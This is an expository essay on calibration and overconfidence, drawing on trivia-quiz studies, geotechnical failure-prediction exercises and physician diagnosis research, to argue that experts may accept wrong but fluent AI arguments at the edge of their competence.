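# Expert overconfidence and calibration as a weakness against persuasive AI arguments

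## What calibration is and how overconfidence could lead an expert to accept a wrong argument

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated engineer who is 80% confident in each of a hundred claims is right about roughly eighty of them. An engineer with the same confidence who is right about only sixty is overconfident. Psychologists have compared confidence with accuracy since at least the 1970s, in students answering trivia questions, weather forecasters and physicians.

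These measurements have a newer use in assessing how well experts judge arguments from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer and argue in ordinary language. LLMs give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, and an expert in the subject is the natural choice to decide whether to accept such an argument. The expert can miss errors and, less visibly, have no idea how many they missed. The Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural-science consultancy, similarly writes in a 2025 guide that people who doubt a mistaken belief usually look the matter up and come to little harm, while people who are sure of it do not look it up.

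### Measuring calibration

A single judgment is not enough to tell whether someone is well calibrated. An engineer who says "70%" and turns out to be wrong may still have chosen the right probability. Plous writes in *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter, that a reliable measurement takes hundreds of judgments. The table below is invented and far too small for a real assessment, but it is large enough to show the arithmetic. In it, an engineer answers twenty yes-or-no questions and gives a probability of being right for each answer.

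| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Squared gaps, right answers | Squared gaps, wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 | 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 | 2.50 |
| All | 20 | 13 | 65% | 1.03 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

The engineer is perfectly calibrated at 60% confidence but overconfident by 20 percentage points at 90%. Over the whole set, the engineer's average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%, so the engineer is overconfident by 10 points on average. Such averages can mislead. Plous gives the case of a person who is 60% confident on half the questions and 100% confident on the other half, and who gets 80% right in both halves. The person's average confidence equals their average accuracy, even though they are underconfident by 20 points on the first half and overconfident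 by 20 points on the second.

The last three columns are used to calculate the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better. The engineer's score is 4.90 / 20 = 0.245. Someone who wrote "50%" beside every answer would score 0.25, so by this measure the engineer's confidence carries almost no information. The three wrong answers given at 90% confidence account for about half of the 4.90 total.

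Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a person's true chance of being right is *q* and the person states *p*. The expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on *p*, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. In the table, stating 90% when the true figure is 70% adds (0.2)² = 0.04 to the penalty per answer, and correcting those ten answers to 70% would lower the engineer's score from 0.245 to 0.225.

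A well-calibrated person is not necessarily a good judge. Someone who was 65% confident in each of twenty answers and got thirteen right would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence levels would not help identify the seven wrong answers. A person who checks arguments also needs the ability to separate right judgments from wrong ones, which researchers call resolution.

For quantities such as a cost or a load, people state ranges instead of probabilities. The hit rate is the share of a person's ranges that contain the true value. For 90% ranges it should be 90%, but it is usually much lower. Plous describes a review of nearly 15,000 judgments in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it 68% of the time.

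### Three errors with one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers have called overconfidence. A student who gets three out of ten questions right but believes they got five has overestimated their performance. A student who thinks they came top of the class when half the class did better has "overplaced" themselves, meaning they overrated themselves against others. Overprecision is being too certain of one's beliefs, and it shows up when people give ranges that are too narrow for their estimates.

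The distinction matters because the errors do not rise and fall together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes that were easy, medium or very hard. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly selected earlier participant. They earned money under a quadratic rule which, like the Brier score, paid best for honest probabilities. On the hard quizzes, the students scored 0.71 on average but believed they had scored 1.50, and they rated themselves too low against the other participant by 1.36 points. Both errors reversed on the easy quizzes, where the students scored 8.86, believed they had scored 8.64, and overrated themselves against the other participant by about half a point.

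In Moore and Healy's explanation, which does not involve vanity, a student expects to score about five out of ten on a quiz and has a gut feeling afterward about how it went. A sensible estimate of the score is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the expectation when the gut feeling is less reliable. After a very hard quiz, the expectation raises the student's estimate of their own score. It raises their estimate of other people's scores even more, because the student has less information about how others did.

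Overprecision appeared on quizzes of every difficulty, following neither pattern. The students were on average 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy's theory does little to explain this overprecision.

For an expert who checks AI arguments, overestimation is probably the most dangerous of these errors. The expert may believe they catch nine in ten of an argument's mistakes when they catch four. Being modest about how they compare with colleagues does little to prevent this. A cardiologist may readily admit that a kidney specialist would be better at checking an argument about kidneys, and still overestimate how many of its mistakes a cardiologist would find. The students on the hard quizzes similarly overestimated their scores, even though they ranked themselves too low against other students.

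### Hard questions and the edge of competence

Overestimation on hard quizzes is a case of the hard–easy effect, in which overconfidence is larger on hard questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones. Plous recounts experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff in which people who were right about half the time were 65 to 70% confident. The gap narrowed as accuracy rose to 80%, and beyond that point people often became underconfident. Professionals show the effect too, as nurses did in a clinical simulation reported in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*. According to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, even an ideal reasoner shows the effect if it does not know how hard each item is. It has to average over all the difficulties an item might have, which makes it too confident on hard items and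 not confident enough on easy ones. The size of the effect is disputed because, as *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* discusses, overconfidence often shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment instead of picking tricky ones.

If overconfidence comes from not knowing how difficult a question is, then the risky questions for an expert are the ones that are harder than they look. Questions at the edge of an expert's competence are close enough to the field to feel familiar, but the expert answers them much less accurately than questions at its centre. For a statistician who designs clinical trials, an argument about a trial's sample size is at the centre, while an argument that a drug works, based on hospital records without any trial, is at the edge. The second argument uses the same notation and most of the same vocabulary, but it can go wrong in ways that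 trial designers are seldom taught to look for.

Experts may be safer on questions far outside their field, because they can tell that the subject is unfamiliar. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which students facing a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student, who presumably knew no more than they did. With news, a familiar subject, people make the opposite error. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, found that about 90% of Americans in two national surveys rated themselves above average at telling false headlines from legitimate ones. On average, respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high. Both findings concern how people rank themselves against others, so they support the idea of an edge only by analogy.

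A closer hint comes from a research review described by the Behavioural Insights Team, which found that experts were often too certain of their answers. This overconfidence was stronger when researchers defined expertise by credentials or job titles than when they tested what the experts knew. A credential covers a whole field, including areas its holder may know less well.

### Confidence in one's answer and confidence in one's checking

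Overconfidence does not necessarily make an expert easy to persuade, because an expert brings two kinds of confidence to an argument, and the two can work against each other.

Confidence in one's answer is how sure a person is of the conclusion they reached before seeing an argument. This confidence should make them resist the argument. An engineer who is certain that a beam is safe will assume that an argument that it is unsafe contains a mistake, perhaps before finding one. Confidence in one's checking is how sure a person is that they would notice an error in an argument. This should make them accept the argument if they look for errors and find none. If the same engineer is certain they would spot any flaw, they will take finding none as proof that the beam is unsafe.

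When the AI argues against a view the expert already holds, the expert's confidence in that view favours rejecting the argument, while confidence in their ability to check it favours accepting it. When the AI argues for that view, both favour acceptance, and the expert has little reason to read closely. Often the expert has no prior answer, particularly when they could not have produced the argument themselves, so their confidence in checking favours acceptance and no existing view counts against it.

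Some evidence fits the idea that people who are surer of their answers change their minds less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about little-known science and technology, before and after an exchange with AI systems. When two AIs argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the people who began less confident gained more. Resistance limited the confident participants' gains, since many had started out wrong. When a single AI argued for one answer, which is closer to an expert reviewing one argument, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

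Confidence in one's ability to argue seems to work differently. Albarracín and Mitchell (2004), in *The Role of Defensive Confidence in Preference for Proattitudinal Information*, measured how sure students were that they could defend their views against attack. In one of their studies, 193 students chose to read a text either for or against abortion. Students who were confident in their defences relied less on their existing views when choosing, and their attitudes then shifted more. Their attitudes before and after reading correlated at 0.37, compared with 0.70 among students who doubted their defences. The choice of text appeared to account for this difference, but an expert assigned to review an argument has no such choice. The study shows that confidence in defending one's views can leave people open to persuasion. It did not test whether they accept errors, since the abortion question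 has no agreed correct answer.

The Decision Lab's *The Role Of Thought Confidence In Persuasion* describes a 2002 experiment by Petty and colleagues that is closer to checking an argument. Students read a message in favour of comprehensive exams and wrote down their thoughts about it. The researchers then told half of them that their thoughts closely matched those of other students, and told the rest that they did not. The students who heard that their thoughts were typical had more reason to trust them, and their attitudes changed more. If an expert's main thought about an argument is "I can find nothing wrong with it", more trust in that thought should make the expert more likely to accept the argument.

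The best recent evidence that confidence in a particular judgment and general confidence have different effects comes from a study of news headlines. In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) asked 503 people to judge whether twenty headlines were true and to state their confidence in each judgment. They measured general confidence separately, by asking people how many nearly unrecognisable images they thought they had identified correctly. People judged headlines more accurately when they were surer of the particular judgment. Those with high general confidence judged them less accurately, although this second result did not reappear in a replication with 498 people. The study did not involve experts or AI arguments, but it suggests that confidence in a particular judgment is a better guide to accuracy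 than general confidence in one's abilities.

### The conjecture in numbers

The conjecture is that experts are most likely to accept a wrong but fluent AI argument at the edge of their competence. In a numerical example, an expert reads 100 AI arguments and accepts every sound one. The example varies only how many of the arguments are wrong and what share of the wrong ones the expert catches.

| Where the arguments fall | Wrong arguments in 100 | Caught | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
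|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the field | 20 | 18 (90%) | 82 | 2 (2.4%) |
| Edge, equally good arguments | 20 | 8 (40%) | 92 | 12 (13%) |
| Edge, worse arguments | 40 | 16 (40%) | 84 | 24 (29%) |

The same result follows from the odds. If the expert catches a share *c* of errors, then finding no error multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/(1 − *c*). At the centre that factor is 10, so odds of 4 to 1 become 40 to 1. At the edge it is about 1.7, so the same odds rise only to between 6 and 7 to 1. Finding no error is therefore much weaker evidence at the edge than at the centre, although it feels the same to the expert.

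Experts would get little warning of this from their own experience. In the second row, the expert finds fewer errors and accepts more arguments than in the first, so the AI appears to have improved. In the third row, the expert rejects 16 arguments, nearly as many as the 18 at the centre, so the number of rejections would look normal even though the share of accepted arguments that were wrong had grown twelvefold. Finding no errors may also make the expert more confident in the check. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), software engineering students rated 82.2% of 962 AI outputs as perfect, and a given student was more confident in their evaluation when they found no flaw than when they found a minor one. These students were novices, and their ratings do not show how many of the outputs were actually perfect.

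An expert who catches 40% of errors accepts the same wrong arguments on a first reading, whether well calibrated or overconfident. Overconfidence matters afterwards, when the expert decides whether to ask for a second check. A well-calibrated expert knows their catch rate is low and can ask for one. An expert who still expects 2.4% of accepted arguments to be wrong believes that about two of the 84 in the third row are bad, and sees no reason to take up a colleague's time for two. In fact 24 are bad, and a colleague who caught 90% of errors would find about 22 of them.

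Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formally model a person checking an LLM's argument. In their model, a passed check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim, whatever the LLM answers. Some tasks have such a limit. If a conference schedule has ten requirements and at least one is broken, an organiser who checks a requirement at random has at least a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault, and twenty such checks leave at most about a 12% chance of missing it. Most expert reading has no comparable guarantee. The model assumes that the reliability of human checking depends on effort, mental load and expertise, and each application has to supply its own estimate of it. An overconfident expert would overestimate their own reliability. The paper does not measure this reliability in people, because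 its simulations used only LLMs.

Even several checks in a row can mislead if they all tend to miss the same kind of error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-written proof that a model had repaired after a checking system called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by AI systems found no errors. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof. The reviewers were machines, but three clean reports from people would have looked just as reassuring.

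### What the conjecture needs

The example describes real experts only if their overconfidence grows at the edge of their competence, AI arguments stay fluent there, and the experts then accept wrong arguments more often than they do in the areas they know best.

The hard–easy effect supports the idea that overconfidence grows as material gets harder, but it mostly concerns people's confidence in their answers. There is little evidence on whether people also overrate their ability to check hard material. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study of AI users at a German institute, found that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the simplest of four mathematical problems to 47.8% on the most complex. On the most complex problem, participants' belief that they had the right answer was 34.6 points above their accuracy, and their confidence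 that they could *prove* the answer right was 13.8 points lower than that belief. So people may sense some of their weakness as checkers, though apparently not all of it. These figures are only suggestive, because the final round had 23 volunteers and no control group. The headline study by Banerjee and colleagues also gives reason for doubt, since it found that confidence in particular judgments did track accuracy.

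An argument's fluency can sway experts because they do not begin by checking every line. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a "smell" that experienced mathematicians get from a human proof before verifying its steps. This sense has worked well enough because people who lack good intuition also tend to leave superficial faults in their proofs, but an AI argument can be wrong without those faults. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a mathematician recounts how an AI assumed that a function's second derivative never changed sign, then treated that derivative as a constant without saying so. The step looked convincing until the mathematician checked it in detail.

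AI arguments may also show more outward signs of rigour without being more accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI persuaders used calculations or step-by-step mathematical logic in 45.1% of the conversations that researchers classified, against 12.5% for human persuaders. False statements or faulty reasoning appeared in about half of the conversations for both AI and human persuaders. None of these sources compares how fluently LLMs write at the centre and at the edge of a reader's competence. The premise that they write as smoothly at the edge is plausible because the edge is a limit of the reader's competence, not the LLM's.

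The other two premises do not by themselves imply that experts accept more wrong arguments at the edge of their field. An expert there may feel uneasy and refuse the argument, or pass it to a specialist. But the expert may also hold a weaker view of the right answer, and so lack the resistance that protects people at the centre. A direct test would give the same experts sound and unsound AI arguments from both the centre and the edge of their field, ask them beforehand what share of errors they expect to catch, and record which arguments they accept. If the conjecture is right, the gap between expected and actual catch rates will widen at the edge, and experts will accept more unsound arguments as it widens. If experts instead lowered their expectations as fast as their catch rates fell, they would still miss errors, but they would know when to ask for help.

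## Engineers predicting when soft ground will fail

Most participants in the studies described so far were students or members of the public. Geotechnical engineers, who predict how soil and rock will behave under load, are a better test of whether professionals know the limits of their judgment. A load test can show which of their predictions was right, and a few research teams have run such tests by loading ground until it failed.

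### Seven experts and one embankment

The best-known exercise used a highway embankment north of Boston. It stood 40 feet high on 120 feet of clay and had been there since 1968, according to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*. In 1974 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) piled more fill on it until it failed. Seven acknowledged experts, invited to an international workshop linked to the test, predicted how much extra fill would make it fail, according to *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian, 2007). Each gave a best estimate, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true figure, and a minimum and maximum. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976.

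The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of extra fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, about 17% too low. Christian considers this a good result because failure depends on total height, and the error is only about 5% of the roughly 59-foot total.

The ranges were much worse. None of the seven experts' 50% ranges contained 18.7 feet, although three or four would be expected to if the experts were well calibrated. Only three of the minimum-to-maximum ranges contained it, and many were no wider than the same expert's 50% range, although they should have been far wider. Moore and Healy call the error of giving ranges that are too narrow overprecision. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that engineers use "minimum" and "maximum" so differently that the words are "essentially meaningless" without a probability attached.

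The workshop's audience did better than the experts, despite having much less time. Twenty-six people submitted estimates, and 16 of their 50% ranges (62%) contained the true figure. If each range had exactly a 50% chance of containing it, 16 or more would do so about 16% of the time, so the result is consistent with good calibration. Christian does not know why the audience did better. Perhaps they knew their estimates were rough and widened their ranges, while longer analysis made the experts overconfident, but the exercise did not test this. Christian also does not describe what soil data the experts had, so it is hard to tell whether they trusted the data or their methods too much.

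The later *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* (Baecher and Bonaparte, 2019) reproduces the experts' chart with the ranges labelled "95% bounds", whereas Christian's fuller account gives 50%. Seven misses would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence if the ranges were 95%.

### How surprising seven misses are

If seven calibrated experts judged independently, the chance that all seven of their 50% ranges would miss the true value is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

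However, the experts were probably not independent. They were predicting the same event, presumably from similar soil data and with methods that the whole profession shares. If the standard tests made the clay look weaker than it was, all seven would have started from an estimate of its strength that was too low. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a survey of risk analysis in geotechnical engineering, explains that random testing errors and local variations in the soil partly average out, but a bias in the measurements affects every prediction based on them. If the seven experts shared so much that they amounted to only three independent judges, the chance that all would miss rises to 12.5%, and if they amounted to two, it rises to 25%.

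A shared bias cannot explain all seven misses, because it would push all the estimates in the same direction. Christian describes the best estimates as spread roughly evenly around the true value. Since no range contained that value, some ranges must have been entirely above it and others entirely below. Experts on opposite sides therefore gave ranges that did not overlap, yet each thought their own range had an even chance of containing the true value. The seven misses are good evidence of overprecision in this group, although they are weaker evidence than the 1-in-128 figure suggests and concern only one embankment.

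### Fifty predictions at Ballina

Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone (2017) ran a larger exercise on soft clay at Ballina, Australia, described in *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise*. They built two nearly identical concrete foundations, each 1.8 metres square, in shallow pits. About a month later they stacked concrete blocks on them until the ground gave way at 205 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 21 tonnes. Entrants had to predict this load and how far the foundation would sink at 25%, 50% and 100% of it. They could use data from more than 15 boreholes and a range of field and laboratory tests. Eighty-eight people in 13 countries submitted 50 predictions, of which 23 came from practitioners, 16 from academics and 11 from undergraduates.

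The predicted failure loads ranged from 130 to 2,239 kN, a seventeenfold spread. Their average was 404 kN, almost twice the true value, and only about one entry in ten came within 20% of the true value. At a quarter of the failure load, the foundation sank 3 millimetres, while predictions ranged from 0.1 to 877 millimetres.

Poor data were not to blame. Doherty and colleagues put the site's strength measurements into a simple computer model, and three of the five kinds available to entrants gave a failure load within about 7% of the true one. A hand calculation would also have worked:

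failure load = *A* × (*N*c × *s* + *N*q × *q*)

Here *A* is the foundation's area, *s* is the strength of the clay and *N*c is a standard multiplier. The last term adds the support from soil pressing down beside the foundation. The most accurate entrant set that term to zero because there was a gap between the foundation and the wall of the pit. With an area of 3.24 square metres, a multiplier of 6 and a strength of 10 kilopascals, the formula gives 194 kN, which the entrant rounded to 200. The least accurate entrant, who predicted 2,239 kN, used the same formula. More elaborate methods did not reliably help, since four of the 17 entries that were more than 100% too high came from detailed computer simulations. Doherty and colleagues attribute the differences to what entrants assumed about the soil and the pit and how they interpreted their results.

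A reviewer who confirmed that the formula was standard and the arithmetic correct might have passed both the best entry and the worst. To tell them apart, the reviewer would have needed to question the strength of the clay or notice the gap around the foundation. An AI-written design report could be wrong in the same places even if every visible step looked correct.

The organisers did not record how confident the entrants were, so the results show large errors but cannot show overconfidence, or whether the more confident entrants were more accurate. Doherty and colleagues found no strong relation between accuracy and whether an entrant was a practitioner, an academic or a student. These categories are rough, but the finding gives no sign that professional practice made people much better at the task. Kelly's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise* describes a related exercise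 with a test embankment, in which predictors were asked to comment on their uncertainty.

Most entrants overestimated how much load the ground could carry, which is a dangerous error, but 88% also overestimated how far the foundation would sink at half the failure load, which is a cautious one. General optimism therefore does not explain the errors well. The two errors are partly linked, because entrants who overestimated the failure load calculated the settlement under too heavy a load.

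The results also support the doubt about whether experts' errors are independent. Forty-one of the 50 entries were too high. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a million. Half of all the predictions fell between 275 and 425 kN, a range that excludes the true value. An engineer at Ballina who took comfort from agreeing with colleagues would have been relying on people who made the same mistake. Christian's general view that experts estimate averages well, and that pooling their opinions improves the estimate, did not hold here.

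### Ranges from other technical fields

One embankment and one pair of foundations are too few to show how well technical experts in general know their limits. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 ranges that experts had given with 90% confidence, for quantities whose true values later became known. The ranges came from a collection at Delft University of Technology. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the collection's 45 panels, on subjects including nuclear safety, chemical plants, flood barriers, aerospace, volcanoes and dams. For each quantity, an expert gave a low value they thought it had a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The 90% range runs from the low value to the high one. The organisers included some questions from the expert's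 own field whose answers they could check, partly so that they could give better-calibrated experts more weight.

Lin and Bier found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions. A single figure for how overconfident "experts" are would hide these differences. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that differences between experts caused less variation than either differences between questions or chance in the true values. They concluded that using test questions to pick out well-calibrated experts might achieve little.

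If so, overconfidence depends more on the question than on the expert. This fits one part of the conjecture, since the same person could be reliable on one question and badly overconfident on the next. But it does not show that the questions that produce overconfidence lie at the edge of the expert's competence. Cooke and Goossens report that experts' performance on general-knowledge quizzes does not predict their performance on questions from their own field, so the quizzes are no substitute for those questions.

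### Was this the centre of their competence or the edge?

Both load tests dealt with problems central to geotechnical engineering. Embankments on clay are standard work in the field, and Doherty and colleagues call the design of a shallow foundation on soft clay a routine task.

Everyday design is easier, though, because the designer just has to make sure that the ground will carry a given load with room to spare. When the ground holds, the designer learns only that the failure load is higher than the load applied. If a building puts 100 kN on a foundation and nothing happens, the true limit could be 200 kN or 600 kN. An engineer can therefore design safe foundations for a whole career and almost never find out how far off their estimates of the failure load were.

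Predicting the exact point of failure therefore resembles working at the edge of one's competence, in that the engineer knows the methods and materials but has had little chance to learn how accurate the answers are. This is an interpretation, because neither exercise included a comparison task from everyday design. If it is right, experts can reach the edge of their competence within their own specialty, on tasks where they get little feedback about their accuracy.

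Cooke and Goossens write that a question calls for expert judgment when related things have been measured but the quantity of interest cannot be. For example, toxicologists may have measured a poison's effect on animals and need to estimate its effect on people. The questions used to test the experts' calibration are about things that have been measured, so good calibration on them may not fully carry over to the question the panel was convened to answer.

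All of this evidence concerns engineers' confidence in their own answers. None of the exercises gave them someone else's prediction and asked whether they would spot a mistake in it. Christian does work through a calculation for a similar kind of search, in which an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a weak layer lies under a site. Each boring has a 30% chance of detecting the layer if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. One clean boring lowers the probability of a weak layer only to 42%, and three lower it to about 29%. An expert who catches 30% of an argument's errors and finds none is in much the same position, but is less likely to know the detection rate.

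### Safety factors and monitoring

Practising engineers could fairly object that they apply a safety factor rather than build on a best estimate. This factor is the ratio of the load the ground can carry to the load they plan to put on it. According to Doherty and colleagues, working loads on foundations are typically 25 to 50% of the failure load, which corresponds to safety factors of two to four. The history of conservatively built earth dams supports this practice. Based on that history, *Risk assessment and dams* (2019) links a safety factor of 1.5 to a yearly failure chance of 1 in 10,000.

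The Ballina predictions give an idea of how much error a safety factor has to allow for. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which each entrant divided their predicted failure load by a safety factor and then loaded the foundation to the result.

| Safety factor | Entries that would have exceeded the true failure load |
|---|---|
| None | 41 of 50 |
| 1.5 | 28 of 50 |
| 2 | 17 of 50 |
| 3 | 3 of 50 |
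| 4 | 2 of 50 |

Real designs would probably have been safer, because designers can choose cautious values for the soil's strength and colleagues may review their work. Still, a safety factor of three would have protected all but three entrants. The method's strength is that the margin does not depend on how uncertain the engineer thinks the estimate is. A reader who accepts an argument usually has no comparable margin to cover errors they missed.

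The other safeguard is the observational method, in which engineers list the ways a project could go wrong, plan a response to each, take measurements during construction and change the design if the ground does not behave as expected. Kelly reports that many of the settlement predictions for embankments on the Ballina highway bypass were inaccurate, and that this method allowed the builders to cope, at a cost. Christian notes that the method requires expensive measurements and access to someone with the authority to change the design midway.

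Monitoring also relies on engineers to interpret the measurements. Baecher and Bonaparte's lecture booklet describes the Crossroads landfill in Maine, which stood on soft, sensitive clay. Several months before it collapsed in 1989, engineers updated their analysis and got a safety factor of about 1.0. For dams, the curves in *Risk assessment and dams* equate that value with a 50% chance of failure within a year. Instruments showed the ground moving 1.5 millimetres a month, which the engineers assessed as "high, but acceptable". Work continued, and a six-foot excavation along the western edge set off a slide of 650,000 cubic yards of waste.

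## Physicians diagnosing easy and hard cases

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues studied whether physicians' confidence falls as a task gets harder, which the load tests could not show for engineers. They asked 118 general internists, recruited from an online community of US physicians, to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder.

CRICO, a malpractice insurer that interviewed two of the researchers, describes an easier case and a harder one. The easier case was a 60-year-old man with three weeks of cramping pain in the lower abdomen, anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool, signs that doctors learn to associate with bowel cancer. The harder case was a 68-year-old man with fever, fatigue, aching joints and pain when he raised his arms, but no swollen joints. Many illnesses could cause those symptoms.

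Each case had four phases, as it might in a clinic: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test. After each phase, the physicians listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 6.4 means 64% confidence, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones.

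### Who asked for help

Before revealing the definitive test, the researchers asked the physicians whether they would want more tests, a second opinion, an informal word with a colleague, a referral or reference materials. More confident physicians requested fewer additional tests. Physicians requested reference materials more often for harder cases.

Physicians' extra requests for reference materials on the harder cases suggest that they noticed something unusual, even though their confidence ratings hardly changed. Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, therefore goes a little too far when he says in the CRICO interview that physicians did not seek help when they most needed it. Looking things up is a limited safeguard, however, because a physician who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may read about the wrong disease.

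The link between confidence and testing supports one step in the conjecture, that overconfident experts see less need for a second check. But it is only a correlation, and the requests were hypothetical and cost nothing. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung) reviews 77 studies of diagnostic confidence. In one, US hospital physicians with lower confidence ordered more tests, which fits the conjecture, but in another, clinicians with higher confidence referred more patients to specialists.

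### Training and experience

In 2005 Friedman and colleagues compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty physicians, each of whom diagnosed nine difficult cases. They called a judgment "aligned" if the person was right and thought so, or was wrong and thought so. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct*, faculty were aligned in 64% of cases, residents in 63% and students in 78%. Faculty tended to be right more often than residents, but were no better at knowing when they were right.

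The students' lead in alignment is weak evidence that they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A student who gets two cases in ten right and trusts none of the answers is aligned in eight, while an equally distrustful faculty physician who gets five right is aligned in only five. The students may have known only that the cases were too hard for them, but that would be enough to make them ask for help. This fits the idea that people are safer when a problem is plainly too hard for them, although Friedman and colleagues did not test it.

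Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies and conclude that diagnostic confidence is poorly calibrated whatever the clinician's experience. The evidence is weaker than that number suggests, because only 33 of the studies analysed calibration and the reviewers did not grade the studies for quality. Some of the 33 found overconfidence and others underconfidence. In some studies, experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence accordingly. In one study of medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with medical knowledge.

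In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) asked 157 European dermatologists and residents to identify dark patches on the face, some of them melanomas, from magnified photographs. Participants with less than a year's experience of examining skin under magnification felt confident in 28% of their assessments, compared with 64.5% for those with more than eight years. Yet the two groups chose the right diagnosis from six options almost equally often, 47.7% and 49.1% of the time.

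Another result suggests that experience added more than confidence. When the task was only to separate melanomas from everything else, confident answers were right between 76% and 80% of the time at every level of experience. The most experienced group was right 71.1% of the time overall, so its less confident answers must have been right only about 55 to 62% of the time. This group was more accurate when it was confident, and it was confident in far more of its answers than the beginners were.

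A study of dentistry parallels Meyer and colleagues' result more closely. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025) gave 71 dentists and 181 students seven cases, each with a photograph and five possible diagnoses. The table compares the easiest and hardest of these cases with the averages from Meyer and colleagues.

| Participants and cases | Right | Average confidence (out of 10) |
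|---|---|---|
| Internists, easier cases | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| Internists, harder cases | 5.8% | 6.4 |
| Dentists and students, easiest case (hairy tongue) | 69.8% | 7.2 |
| Dentists and students, hardest case (facial palsy) | 34.9% | 6.3 |

The facial palsy case shows that people can misdiagnose a familiar problem. Most participants recognised that a facial nerve was paralysed, but some chose the wrong side of the face. The healthy muscles pull the mouth towards their side, which can make that side look like the affected one. Because these participants had recognised the condition, they may have had good reason to feel confident about most of their answer, without any warning that they had the side wrong.

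Experience does not reliably improve calibration, perhaps partly because physicians often never learn how a case turned out. Ashley Meyer makes this point in the CRICO interview and sees regular feedback as the ideal remedy. The geotechnical engineers had a similar problem.

Clinicians grew more confident when they received extra patient information, even though it had no diagnostic value, according to findings collected by Aiyer and colleagues. Clinicians who received an early suggestion of a diagnosis found it hard to ignore and considered fewer alternatives. An AI argument can supply both a suggested answer and plenty of supporting detail, though these studies did not use arguments written by AI.

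### How statistics can produce a hard–easy effect

Part of the 58-point gap on the harder cases could arise without a large psychological failing. The simplest reason is that a group that is right 5.8% of the time can be underconfident by at most 5.8 points but overconfident by up to 94.2.

Random error in people's ratings can also look like bias. Suppose a physician has a 70% chance of being right on every case and knows it, but states 60% or 80% at random. The diagnoses in both groups will be right 70% of the time, so the physician will look overconfident on those given at 80% and underconfident on those given at 60%. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis.

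Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, reply that this problem does not affect the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. In the example both averages are 70%, so comparing them correctly shows that the physician is calibrated. The gap in Meyer and colleagues' study is also a difference between these two averages. Random error can still raise average confidence when it is near zero, because ratings have more room to move up than down, but the effect is small. If physicians correctly believed they had a 5.8% chance of being right, and their ratings varied with a standard deviation of 14 points (roughly what researchers have estimated from quizzes), setting the negative values to zero would raise the average only to about 9%.

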